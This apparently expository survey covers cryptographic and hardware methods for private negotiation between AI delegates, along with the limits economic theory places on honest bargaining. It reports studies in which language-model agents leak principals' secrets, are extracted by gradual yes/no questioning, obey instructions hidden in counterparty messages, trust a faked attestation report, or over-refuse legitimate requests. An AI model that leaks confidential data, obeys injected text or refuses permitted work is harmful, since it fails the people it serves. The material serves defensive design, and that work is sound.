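A server can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before having to refresh it. This refresh, called bootstrapping, is much slower than a multiplication. Non-linear functions need frequent refreshes because encrypted numbers support little besides addition and multiplication. The server therefore approximates a function such as 1/x by repeating a formula until the result is accurate enough. Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) explain in *HEAT* that more repetitions make the result more precise but require more refreshes, which account for most of the delay. They trained GPT-2 to tolerate cruder approximations. The model then needed 3.1 times fewer repetitions and 1.6 times fewer refreshes, and produced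 text 1.4 times faster.

Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that non-linear functions took more than 70% of the time when an encrypted model wrote one token after another. Part of the reason is that the usual scheme packs tens of thousands of numbers into each encrypted message and performs the same operation on all of them. This is efficient when the model reads a long prompt, but it leaves most of the space empty when the model writes one token at a time.

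Combining two encryption schemes can speed up softmax. A packed scheme, which processes many numbers at once, computes the exponentials, and a second scheme, which handles numbers individually, looks up the result of the single division in an encrypted table. In one example, softmax took 44.1 seconds with the packed scheme alone, 57.9 with the second alone, and 22.2 with both.

Yu and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B would need 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token with this method on one A100 graphics card, depending on the length of the text so far. They based the estimate on measurements of the separate components and assumed a semi-honest server.

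On one card, an encrypted model today is about as slow as PUMA was in 2023, but it no longer needs three servers that don't collude. Much of the improvement to 33 seconds comes from using eight cards. Together, the eight cards use 264 seconds of computing per token, not far below Yu and colleagues' best time of 311 seconds.

Adding more graphics cards also helps less and less. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides the work between cards. With it, processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B took 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 21.6 seconds on eight. Eight cards were only about four times as fast as one because some steps have to wait for others and the cards have to exchange data.

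Reading has nevertheless become much faster. Park and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs. A system from You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds, also on eight H100s.

Encrypting less of the prompt also saves time. Park and colleagues' system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128, or roughly 100 words. It leaves the rest unencrypted and takes 85 seconds to process the whole prompt. Ana and Ben could use this system for a long standard contract followed by a short confidential passage.

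Delegates could therefore already use a model to answer a short question about a small amount of private text without trusted hardware. If Ana's project description and Ben's list of conditions totaled 100 words, and the answer was "yes" or "no", the model would need about two minutes. These systems were built for one client with one key, so the delegates would have to add a jointly held decryption key. They would also have to rely on Llama 2, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones.

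### What a proof of inference costs

Until recently, proofs of inference also took far too long to be useful. *DiFR* (2025) lists two earlier results:

- 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, using a general-purpose compiler that turns models into proofs;
- 803 seconds per run of a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a system designed for language models, plus 986 seconds to generate commitments.

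*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Once the reply is complete, a prover can instead check all its tokens in one run of the model, because the model's output at each position depends only on the text before it.

Solberg's Sable proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, or about 23 milliseconds per token. The table gives his results for three workloads. The last column uses his rental price of $2.50 per hour for the card.

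| Workload | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | 6.4 cents |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s | 17.6 cents |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | 28 cents |

Proving with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as a fast conventional version. A cost of six cents hardly matters in a negotiation over a few hundred dollars. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so these figures apply only when the weights can be public and the person checking may see the text.

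Hiding the weights does not have to make the process much slower. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 with zero knowledge included. It reaches this speed on batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, so a batch takes just under four minutes. Its model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, which limits the computation needed.

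Memory is the main obstacle for provers, because they have to commit to intermediate results that the model would normally discard at once. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers. At 4 bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, but the graphics card has only 96 gigabytes. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates many results instead of storing them. Even so, it used 72 GiB on the card and 175 GiB of ordinary memory, and it ran out of space on the card when Solberg tried a text twice as long. FlashProve needs about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

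Long texts also take more time per token to prove because the model compares every token with all earlier ones. One text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four shorter texts with the same total length.

A delegate without a suitable graphics card can prove very little. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run over 16 tokens on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Sable took less time than the GPT-2 Small run to prove 256 times as many tokens on a model about 260 times as large, but it used different software as well as a graphics card.

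Customers who need less certainty could use checks that take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to all intermediate values and opening only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama-2-7B. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also contains readable intermediate values and weights, so it would suit a delegate with an open model and no secret in its prompt.

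### What sealed hardware costs

Sealed hardware is much faster because the chip calculates with ordinary numbers. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that language models on H100 cards processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. If Solberg's unprotected 32-billion-parameter model slowed down by 8%, it would produce 10,000 tokens in less than nine minutes.

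Most of this overhead comes from moving data. The processor and the graphics card have to encrypt what they send each other, since someone could tap the connection between them. The weights are sent once, when the model loads. After that, mainly prompts and answers are sent, and the card spends most of its time calculating. This fits with Chrapek and colleagues' finding that the overhead shrinks as inputs get longer and the card serves more requests at once. Forough and colleagues nevertheless list the overhead for large language models on sealed graphics cards as an open problem.

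Models run much more slowly without a sealed graphics card. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ran 14 times slower inside an Intel TDX machine than on an unprotected graphics card. The same processor was 13 times slower than the card even with no protection, so nearly all of the slowdown came from not using the card.

*SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the sensitive parts of the model in an enclave on the processor and runs the rest on an ordinary graphics card. It produced 8.4 tokens per second, taking about twice as long as the card alone but running 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone. Each block of data took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move from the card to the processor. If every layer of a 32-layer model sent back two blocks, these transfers would add about 16 milliseconds per token.

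In return for the low price, delegates have to trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the building.

### Think in private, compute together

Delegates can avoid most of these costs by keeping the language model out of the joint computation. In this hybrid design:

1. Ana's delegate studies her plans, her budget and her other offers on her own hardware, and concludes that the workshop is worth 70 to her.
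2. Ben's delegate does the same on his hardware and arrives at a cost of 40.
3. The two delegates enter only these numbers into a garbled circuit, which returns "trade at 55".

Both models run at full speed on readable data, because each handles only data its own principal has already given it. Only the 3-kilobyte circuit needs cryptography. The Danish sugar-beet auction worked the same way: farmers chose their bids privately, and the servers only added and compared them.

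Khambhati and colleagues consider MPC impractical for AI and, as in the hybrid design, use it for only a small part of the work. However, they leave the rest to a cloud service. The hybrid design doesn't require trusting a cloud company, because no computer ever holds both sides' data.

The drawback is that nobody can reason about the two sets of data together. Suppose Ben's cost is 40 because he uses the workshop during the day, and Ana would be just as happy to come in the evening, when lending it would cost him 5. A model that read both calendars would find the evening option. The circuit receives only Ana's value of 70 and Ben's cost of 40, so it returns a price for the daytime, and the delegates miss the better deal. If Ana's value had been 30, they would have found no deal, even though an evening arrangement would have left both better off.

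The delegates can recover some of this by giving the circuit more options. Each delegate could assign a number to every time slot, and the circuit could pick the slot with the largest difference between value and cost. For each slot, the circuit subtracts the cost from the value, compares the result with the best so far, and keeps the better slot and its price. This takes about 140 AND gates, or 4.5 kilobytes, so 1,000 slots would need about 4.5 megabytes.

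This approach quickly becomes impractical as an agreement gains more terms. Ten yes-or-no terms have 1,024 combinations, which is still easy to handle. Twenty terms have about a million, which would require almost 5 gigabytes of tables, and each delegate would have to value every combination. The delegates could instead value each term separately, but then they could not express that Ana wants the lathe only if she also gets the evening slot.

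The circuit can only choose among options that someone has already listed. If neither delegate lists the evening slot, the circuit can't choose it. The delegates could discuss possible terms openly before they enter any numbers, but Ana's delegate may not want to reveal that she is free in the evenings. They could instead let a model in sealed hardware read both calendars and propose a list. The delegates would then value the options privately and use a garbled circuit to choose one, so only the calendars' privacy would depend on the hardware.

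| Task | Affordable method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the midpoint rule to two numbers | Garbled circuit | A few kilobytes |
| Choose the best of 1,000 listed options | Garbled circuit | 4.5 megabytes |
| Answer yes or no about 100 confidential words without trusting hardware | Homomorphic encryption | Two minutes on eight graphics cards, plus the cost of a joint key |
| Answer questions about long documents from both sides | Language model in sealed hardware | 4–8% fewer tokens per second, plus any checks for leaks |
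| Write 10,000 tokens based on both sides' secrets | Language model in sealed hardware | Minutes, compared with almost four days under homomorphic encryption |
| Prove that a public model wrote a reply | Proof of inference on a graphics card | 6 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Prove that a secret model wrote a reply | Zero-knowledge proof of inference | About four minutes on one H100 for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |

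## Can current AI agents use these tools without leaking secrets themselves?

A garbled circuit keeps Ana's number, 70, out of the protocol's messages, but it can't stop her delegate from typing the number into an ordinary message to Ben's delegate. Current language models disclose secrets often enough that Ana should not rely on one to keep a number secret once it has read it. Her delegate can still use the protocol safely if ordinary code holds the number and runs it, although this limits what the two delegates can discuss.

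### How often delegates give secrets away

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, rents and sales for a simulated person in 1,435 test scenarios. Each model's instructions included the worst terms the person would accept. The counterparty was a fixed program that exploited any limit it learned, so Liu could calculate how much money each leak cost the person.

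The models told the other side their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Even Gemma-4-26B-A4B, one of the two models that did so least often, once asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint unless the parties agreed on at least $145, and it got $145. Liu also wrote a simple rule-based agent, which secured on average 70% of the gain available above the limit. When Liu added one sentence that disclosed the limit, the agent secured none of that gain.

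These losses are a worst case, because language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu also turned off extended reasoning where possible and did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did include such models. It gave each model a document, a task and a privacy policy, and had another model try to extract the protected facts. Across 7,852 cases, the frontier models withheld more than 99% of these facts, while the weakest small models gave away over half. The most effective attacks were series of yes/no questions and gradual questioning over several turns. The scoring looked for literal matches, so it missed any fact that a model leaked in paraphrase.

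Secrets are harder to keep when they affect what a party can agree to. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents that were trying to reach a deal and were not told to attack one another. GPT-5 then judged from the transcripts which secrets a reader could infer. The agents' instructions listed the secrets and the penalties for revealing them, but GPT-5 agents still leaked 25.0% of their secrets, Claude Opus 4.1 agents 31.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents 50.7%. Many of these leaks were hints, and GPT-5 agents fully disclosed only 5.0% of their secrets.

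### What an agent can know about where it runs

In the NDAI bargaining model, Ben's delegate should describe his whole invention only if it is running inside a TEE, and otherwise reveal none of it. A language model can't detect by itself whether it is in a TEE, because it performs the same calculation on a sealed server as on an ordinary one. All its information about its surroundings comes from its context window, the text it uses to write a reply. If Ana owns the machine, she can add "attestation valid" to that text herself.

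Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied this problem in *Security awareness in LLM agents* after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They had expected confidential negotiation to produce more alliances, but the language models formed fewer and weaker ones. They suspected that the models did not recognise this protection.

In the experiment, ten models played the seller of an invention and replied to a buyer who asked for full technical details. Each model did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. The prompt stated either that the model was running outside a TEE, where messages might leak, or that it was inside one. In two of the conditions, the model also had to call a tool that reported whether attestation had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing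 to 1 for everything.

| Model | Told it is outside a TEE | Told it is inside a TEE | Inside, and the check passes | Inside, but the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
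| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by almost half. After a failed check, every model disclosed less than it did when the prompt said there was no TEE. A successful check had no consistent effect. Seven models disclosed more than they had with the claim alone, and three disclosed less. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of its runs after a successful check. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models respond reliably to signs of danger but not to evidence of safety.

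No model was running in a TEE, and the researchers had made up the tool's reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore disclosed most of the details in response to a false report, which it could not have detected from its context. The scores only indirectly measure how safe a model believed its surroundings to be, since a seller might also withhold details as a bargaining tactic.

A more capable model might verify the attestation signature itself, but Ana could show it a genuine signature from a different machine. Ben can avoid this problem by having ordinary code on his own computer, rather than the model, verify the attestation and encrypt the design with the sealed program's key before he uploads anything. His delegate then receives the design only if the check has passed, so it doesn't have to judge the evidence. The check still depends on the hardware, and an attacker with a stolen attestation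 key could defeat it.

### Why ordinary conversation has no security proof

A simulator can fake a protocol's random-looking messages, such as the share 467 in the addition example, without knowing the secret. Nobody can show that a simulator could also fake a sentence from a language model that has read the secret number, 70, because the model's choice of words may depend on that number in ways nobody has specified.

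A single sentence can also easily contain a secret. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, one token can carry more than 16 bits, and seven bits are enough to encode any number from 0 to 100. Ana's delegate can also leak information without a code, for example by saying "That's slightly more than we hoped to pay," which narrows the range of possible values.

A filter can block the text "70" but not every remark that hints at it. Whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on the recipient. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may want to share with a physician but not a loan officer, and notes that filters based on content alone cannot catch disclosures to the wrong recipient. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests for sensitive conclusions that an agent can reach only by combining the results of several tools. A filter that checks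 each result separately could miss these conclusions.

### AgentCrypt

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, argue that a language model should never be responsible for enforcing secrecy, because its behaviour is a matter of probability. In their view, a score below 100% on a security test means that a known attack works. A perfect score isn't enough either, because attackers can design new attacks for the particular system. Their team at J.P. Morgan therefore assumes that the model may do anything and surrounds it with ordinary code that encrypts what it sends. The framework has three levels:

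- Level 1 sends data unencrypted and is suitable only for public information.
- Level 2 lets an agent fetch records, but a tool encrypts each one first, so that only people authorised to see that record can read it.
- Level 3 also lets an agent calculate with private data. The code encrypts the result so that only someone authorised to see all the inputs can read it. If the agent must not see the data either, it can use homomorphic encryption.

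At level 2, suppose a manager named Alice is entitled to see Aron's salary, but the agent fetches Aaron's by mistake. The tool has encrypted Aaron's record for his manager, so Alice can't read what she receives. The agent has failed at its task, but Aaron's salary stays private.

The level 3 rule also prevents a less obvious leak. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either salary, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Since the answer depends on Charlie's salary, the code encrypts it so that Alice can't read it.

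Karthikeyan and colleagues define a system as secure if the code around the model releases only authorised data, even when an attacker controls the random choices behind the model's words and so effectively controls its output. They report that privacy was preserved in all 914 scenarios and that 84% of tasks were completed correctly.

The design should guarantee perfect privacy, so the second figure is more informative, but it is inflated because the total counts the same 144 ordinary tasks four times, once for each type of error. In the other 338 scenarios, which involve deliberate attacks and confusions such as mixed-up identities, the average is about 63%. Agents handled only 10% of the 34 scheduling and negotiation scenarios correctly, and none of the 12 based on real data thefts.

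The guarantee also covers only data that someone has already labelled with an access policy. If a label is missing, the system stops with an error instead of releasing the data.

AgentCrypt suits an organisation that already knows who may see what. But Ana and Ben's price of 55 depends on both of their private numbers, so under the default rule only someone authorised to see both numbers could read it, and neither of them is. AgentCrypt allows exceptions for approved tools, and the midpoint rule could be one. In the basic version of level 3, though, the agent that does the calculation sees the raw data, so Ana and Ben would both have to trust whoever runs that agent, unless they used a garbled circuit instead.

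### Keeping the number away from the model that talks

Ana could combine a guard of ordinary code with the hybrid design, in which each side works out its number privately and a garbled circuit applies the pricing rule. She would use two separate models:

1. The first reads her plans, budget and other offers on a computer with no outside connection. It can output only a whole number from 0 to 100.
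2. Fixed code checks that the output is such a number and enters it into the garbled circuit.
3. The second model discusses dates, equipment and wording with Ben's delegate. It sees only facts that Ana has cleared for disclosure, and never the number.
4. The code passes the agreed price to the second model. Only the code can sign the contract.

If Ben's delegate tricks the second model into revealing everything it knows, Ana's 70 still stays secret. A guard that only controls signing would not protect it. Liu tested such a guard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The guard stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosure, because it did not inspect messages.

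The two models must not share memory, logs or tools that could carry the secret from one to the other. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, warns that data can leak at any step of a task, not only in the final answer. The benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) monitors seven channels for such leaks. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports that the benchmark found leaks in 68.8% of cases in messages between agents, compared with 27.2% in channels that people see.

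When the second model needs an answer that depends on private facts, such as whether Ana could accept a later date, the code can restrict the first model to a short list of permitted answers. Requiring a particular format is not enough, because a field that accepts any text can still hold a secret. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested four older models with requests designed to extract personal data. When the prompt described the recipient as an AI agent instead of a human, the share of plain-text replies that leaked rose from 83.3% to 94.8%. When the models had to reply in JSON, a format with named fields, the type of recipient made almost no difference, but about 83% of replies still leaked.

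The code must also limit how many questions it answers. Seven yes/no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 100. Ben's delegate could ask whether Ana would pay 50, then 75, then 62, and soon learn that her limit is 70.

### What the guard costs

The model that talks can't use private facts to persuade the other side or spot a better trade, such as the evening slot. If Ben's delegate makes an unexpected offer, such as a lower price in return for help with his accounts, the first model has to value it and someone has to add it to the circuit. Ana also has to decide in advance which facts are safe to share, and she may not foresee how Ben could combine them.

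For routine bargaining, the loss may be small. Liu's rule-based agent met all its obligations and reached the right outcome in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model. It also secured more than twice as much of the available gain. But Liu wrote the rules knowing how the scenarios had been generated, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules could handle an unfamiliar negotiation.

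Some secrets, such as the design of Ben's invention, can't be expressed as a number or a short list. For these, the delegates still need a model that reads the secret inside sealed hardware, along with checks on what leaves the hardware, like those Duddu and He tested.

### What better models would change

Many of the leaks are faults of present models that training can reduce. A better model wouldn't state its limit for no reason or obey instructions hidden in the other side's messages. Liu's models obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included them. The frontier models in POLAR-Bench already perform far better than the small ones, but disclosing just under 1% of protected facts is still far above the one-in-a-trillion failure rates that designers of cryptographic protocols aim for.

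Researchers disagree about whether a model can be both discreet and useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 frontier models against a counterparty that probed and pressured them. Nine failed their principals in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, such as when a principal asked for a summary of her own notes. Adding rules to the prompt, or training smaller models to imitate a well-prompted one, either reduced leaks but increased refusals, or did the reverse. Li and Shi, one of whom works for a company that sells negotiating agents, think this trade-off is structural. Zheng and colleagues think it is not fundamental, because several models in their test scored well on both privacy and usefulness.

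The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. Zheng and colleagues label each fact in advance as needed for the task, protected or irrelevant, so a model can score perfectly on both measures. In the negotiations that Juneja and colleagues designed, the private facts determine which agreements are possible. However capable a delegate was, it would give something away if it let those facts influence what it said, and it could miss a deal if it never did. With a garbled circuit, Ana's 70 can affect the price without affecting anything her delegate says before the result is known.

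## Why would a delegate give the protocol true inputs?

A delegate often would not give true inputs. A garbled circuit applies the agreed rule to whatever numbers the delegates enter, and under the midpoint rule both Ana's and Ben's delegates do better on average by entering false ones. Some trades that would have helped both principals then don't happen. Neither cryptography nor any pricing rule fully prevents this. The delegates can avoid the problem if the protocol accepts only facts that an outside authority has certified, but usually nobody can certify what the workshop is worth to Ana.

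### How far to shade a number

Suppose both delegates know that Ana's value and Ben's cost are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Ana's value is 70. If both delegates enter true numbers, she gains 12.25 on average over all the costs Ben might have. If Ben's delegate stays honest but hers enters 46.67, she misses the trades in which his cost lies between 46.67 and 70, but she pays less in all the others, and her average gain rises to 16.33.

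Ben's delegate has the same temptation in the other direction. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this situation, in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers that determine whether they trade and at what price. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. For the workshop, one equilibrium is:

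- Ana's delegate enters (2/3)v + 8.33;
- Ben's delegate enters (2/3)c + 25.

When Ana's value is 70, her delegate enters 55. Ben's entries are spread evenly between 25 and 91.67, so entering 56 instead would give her a 1.5% chance of a trade she would otherwise have missed. Such a trade is worth 15 to her, so the average gain is 0.225. But the higher entry would also raise the price by 0.5 in every trade she would have made anyway. The chance of such a trade is 45%, so the average cost is also 0.225. The gain and the cost cancel at exactly 55, so her delegate has no reason to enter 56.

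Ben's delegate enters 51.67 instead of his true cost of 40. The circuit receives 55 and 51.67, and returns "trade at 53.33". If Ana's value had been 60, her delegate would have entered 48.33. That is below 51.67, so the circuit would have returned "no deal", and Ana and Ben would have missed out on a gain of 20.

In this equilibrium the delegates trade only if v exceeds c by at least 25. About 44% of the mutually beneficial trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so Ana and Ben lose only about 16% of the total gain.

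### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The delegates could look for a rule that rewards honesty better than the midpoint does. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such rule can be perfect. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single object. Lecture notes from Ohio State University add that the object is indivisible.
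- Each knows its own valuation and sees the other's as an independent random draw. Every value within a certain range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Each side's gain is simply the difference between the price and its valuation.
- The rule is incentive compatible, so neither side expects to gain by misreporting.
- The rule is individually rational, so neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation.
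- Nobody else puts money in.

No rule that meets these conditions can ensure that the two sides trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

To see why, suppose a rule brought about every good trade between Ana and Ben and also made honest reporting the best choice. With a value of 70, Ana would trade whenever Ben's cost was below 70, which is 70% of the time. If her value were 71, she could still report 70. She would then gain 0.70 more than a buyer whose value was 70, because she would get the workshop just as often and it would be worth 1 more to her. The rule must therefore give her at least as much for reporting 71. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value v must gain at least v²/200 on average. This is 24.5 for a value of 70, and 16.67 averaged over all values.

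The same reasoning applies to Ben, who must also gain 16.67 on average. Together they would need 33.33. But all the good trades between them create only 16.67 on average, so someone else would have to pay the rest.

The best rule that does meet the conditions copies the result of the shaded bids:

- if v exceeds c by at least 25, Ana gets the workshop and pays (v + c + 50)/3;
- otherwise there is no deal.

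With inputs of 70 and 40, the price is again 53.33. Both delegates can now enter their true numbers because the rule already includes the shading. With inputs of 60 and 40, the trade still fails.

Delegates may find it hard to stick to this rule. After a "no deal", both know that the gap is below 25 but that a good trade may still exist, so they will want to try again. If they expected a second round, giving true inputs in the first would no longer be safe. They would have to commit in advance to treating "no deal" as final.

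### Why cryptography leaves the theorem standing

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result holds even if a perfect intermediary takes both parties' reports, applies any rule they like and reveals only the outcome. A secure protocol does the same job as that intermediary, so it cannot achieve more.

A more elaborate protocol with many rounds of messages would not help either. Suppose someone found one in which self-interested delegates reached every good trade. An ideal third party could then ask Ana and Ben for their true numbers and play both delegates' strategies itself. If Ana gave a false number, the third party would play the strategy of a buyer with a different value. She could already have played that strategy in the original protocol, and it would not have helped her. So she would do best to tell the truth, and the third party would be applying the kind of rule that the theorem excludes.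 Economists call this argument the revelation principle. Ana could use the proofs that Canetti and colleagues devised to check that a hidden rule is incentive compatible, but the theorem would still rule out one that is also efficient.

The delegates can avoid this problem only if one of the conditions changes. If Ana's value were certain to be above 60 and Ben's cost certain to be below 50, the ranges would not overlap, and both would always accept a fixed price of 55. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) cites a series of results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In the Danish sugar-beet auction, for example, a typical farmer could hardly change the price by bidding untruthfully. The paper also mentions that two traders who expect large gains can sometimes trade efficiently if a third party, who needs no private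 information, absorbs any difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that gains are value minus price. They show that efficient trade is possible for goods that people want more as they get richer, if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly. This probably helps little with a small rental, because paying 55 instead of 50 would hardly change how rich Ana is.

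### When people only want the answer

Sometimes the parties have nothing to trade and only want to learn a result. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in 2005 under the name non-cooperative computation. In their model, each party has one private bit and reports a bit to a trusted centre, which announces the value of a yes-or-no function of the reports. Each party wants above all to know the correct answer and, second to that, wants the others not to know it.

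Shoham and Tennenholtz found two reasons why such parties might lie:

- A party may already know the answer. Suppose the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1. A party with a 0 knows that the answer is 0, so it can report a 1 and mislead the other at no cost to itself.
- A party may be able to undo its own lie. Suppose the answer is 1 if the two bits differ. A party that reports the wrong bit gets the wrong answer, reverses it, and is then the only one who knows the truth.

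The parties will compute any other yes-or-no function honestly, such as the majority of three bits. If a party with a 1 reports 0 and the centre announces 0, that answer is correct if the other two bits are both 0 but wrong if they differ. The party can't tell which is the case, and it cares most about being right, so it reports its true bit.

Someone can lie about their input to an average and still learn the correct answer. If two people securely compute their average salary, one of them can overstate their salary by 10,000 and subtract 5,000 from the result, which gives them the true average while the other person gets a wrong one. Comparing two numbers is safer, because a liar usually cannot work out the correct answer. The exception is someone whose number is at the end of the possible range, such as a buyer whose value is the maximum of 100, because they know the answer beforehand.

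This model fits delegates that are pooling research data or checking whether they have a client in common, but not Ana and Ben's bargaining. There, the answer also sets the price, so a delegate might accept a slightly wrong answer to get a better price.

### What changes when delegates can verify types

The economist Françoise Forges asked in 2013 what parties with private information could achieve if they could make binding commitments. In her model, each party chooses a commitment device, which determines its action based on the devices the others choose. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that the outcomes of her model must still be incentive compatible, since nobody can check a reported type. So commitments alone would not secure the trade between 60 and 40.

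DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this requirement by letting devices disclose verified types. A party can show its true type or nothing, but it cannot show a false type. It can also set conditions on disclosure, such as showing its type only to parties that have chosen an agreed device.

Their theorem states that an outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that some joint policy produces it. The policy may use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that everyone can see.
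- It is interim individually rational. Each party, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much from the policy as it could get if the others did their best to punish it.

The second condition is x(t) ≥ max E[u(t, a, punishment)]. The left-hand side, x(t), is the payoff a party of type t expects from the joint policy, and the right-hand side is the payoff it expects from its best action a against the punishment. The midpoint rule meets this condition for Ana and Ben. The worst Ben can do to Ana is refuse her the workshop, which leaves her with 0, and the rule never gives her less than that.

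The proof describes devices that produce the desired outcome. Each device follows the same instructions:

1. Disclose the owner's type to every party that has chosen the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the others have chosen it, carry out the joint policy.
3. If one party has chosen something else, punish that party.

If everyone chooses the agreed device, everyone sees all the types and can carry out the policy. If one party deviates, the others still see one another's types and can coordinate the punishment, while the deviator stays uninformed. By the second condition, the deviator expects no more than it would have got by cooperating. Parties don't need a separate reward for honesty, because Ana, for example, might prefer the policy to treat her as a buyer with a value of 55, but she can't produce a verified value of 55, and showing nothing counts as deviating.

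### From devices to programs

Two devices that each wait for the other to disclose would wait forever. The proof avoids this by having each device check which device the other party has chosen, rather than what that device will do. But this means Ana's device rejects any device except the one it expects, even one that would have behaved identically. Tennenholtz's original cooperating programs had the same weakness. They cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls brittle.

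DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that bases its decisions on how other programs behave. With a small probability ε, it discloses its type without further checks. Otherwise, it runs the other party's program to see whether that program would disclose and cooperate, and then does the same. The other program may run the first one in turn, but the chain eventually ends because each run may skip the check with probability ε. A shared random signal makes all copies stop checking at the same moment, so honest copies always cooperate.

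A cheater can occasionally exploit the unconditional step. Its average gain is at most [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1] times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say their framework is an idealised standard that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions meet. Besides verified types, it needs binding commitments and a way to show that the program a party displays is the one that governs its behaviour. Displaying the program may also reveal private information stored in it, and delegates from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments.

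The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties will reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a proof that any pair of fixed actions that is stable in an ordinary game stays stable when programs can inspect each other, however much they can see. For example, if Ben's delegate always enters 100 and Ana's always enters 0, neither can gain by changing its number while the other's stays the same. They could keep entering those numbers even with full access to each other's code.

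The main drawback for delegates with secrets is that this equilibrium discloses their types to the counterpart. Ben's delegate sees Ana's 70. This doesn't harm Ana in the current deal, because Ben's device has already fixed what he will do with the number, but it could harm her in later deals.

To reduce this exposure, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and pass on only the agreed actions and whatever types the devices have released. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They also mention secure multiparty computation as a tool. Ana's and Ben's delegates could use a circuit that checks an authority's signature on each input, then applies the midpoint rule and outputs only the result. With two parties, punishment doesn't require either side to disclose its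 type, since each can refuse to trade.

### A war that neither country wants

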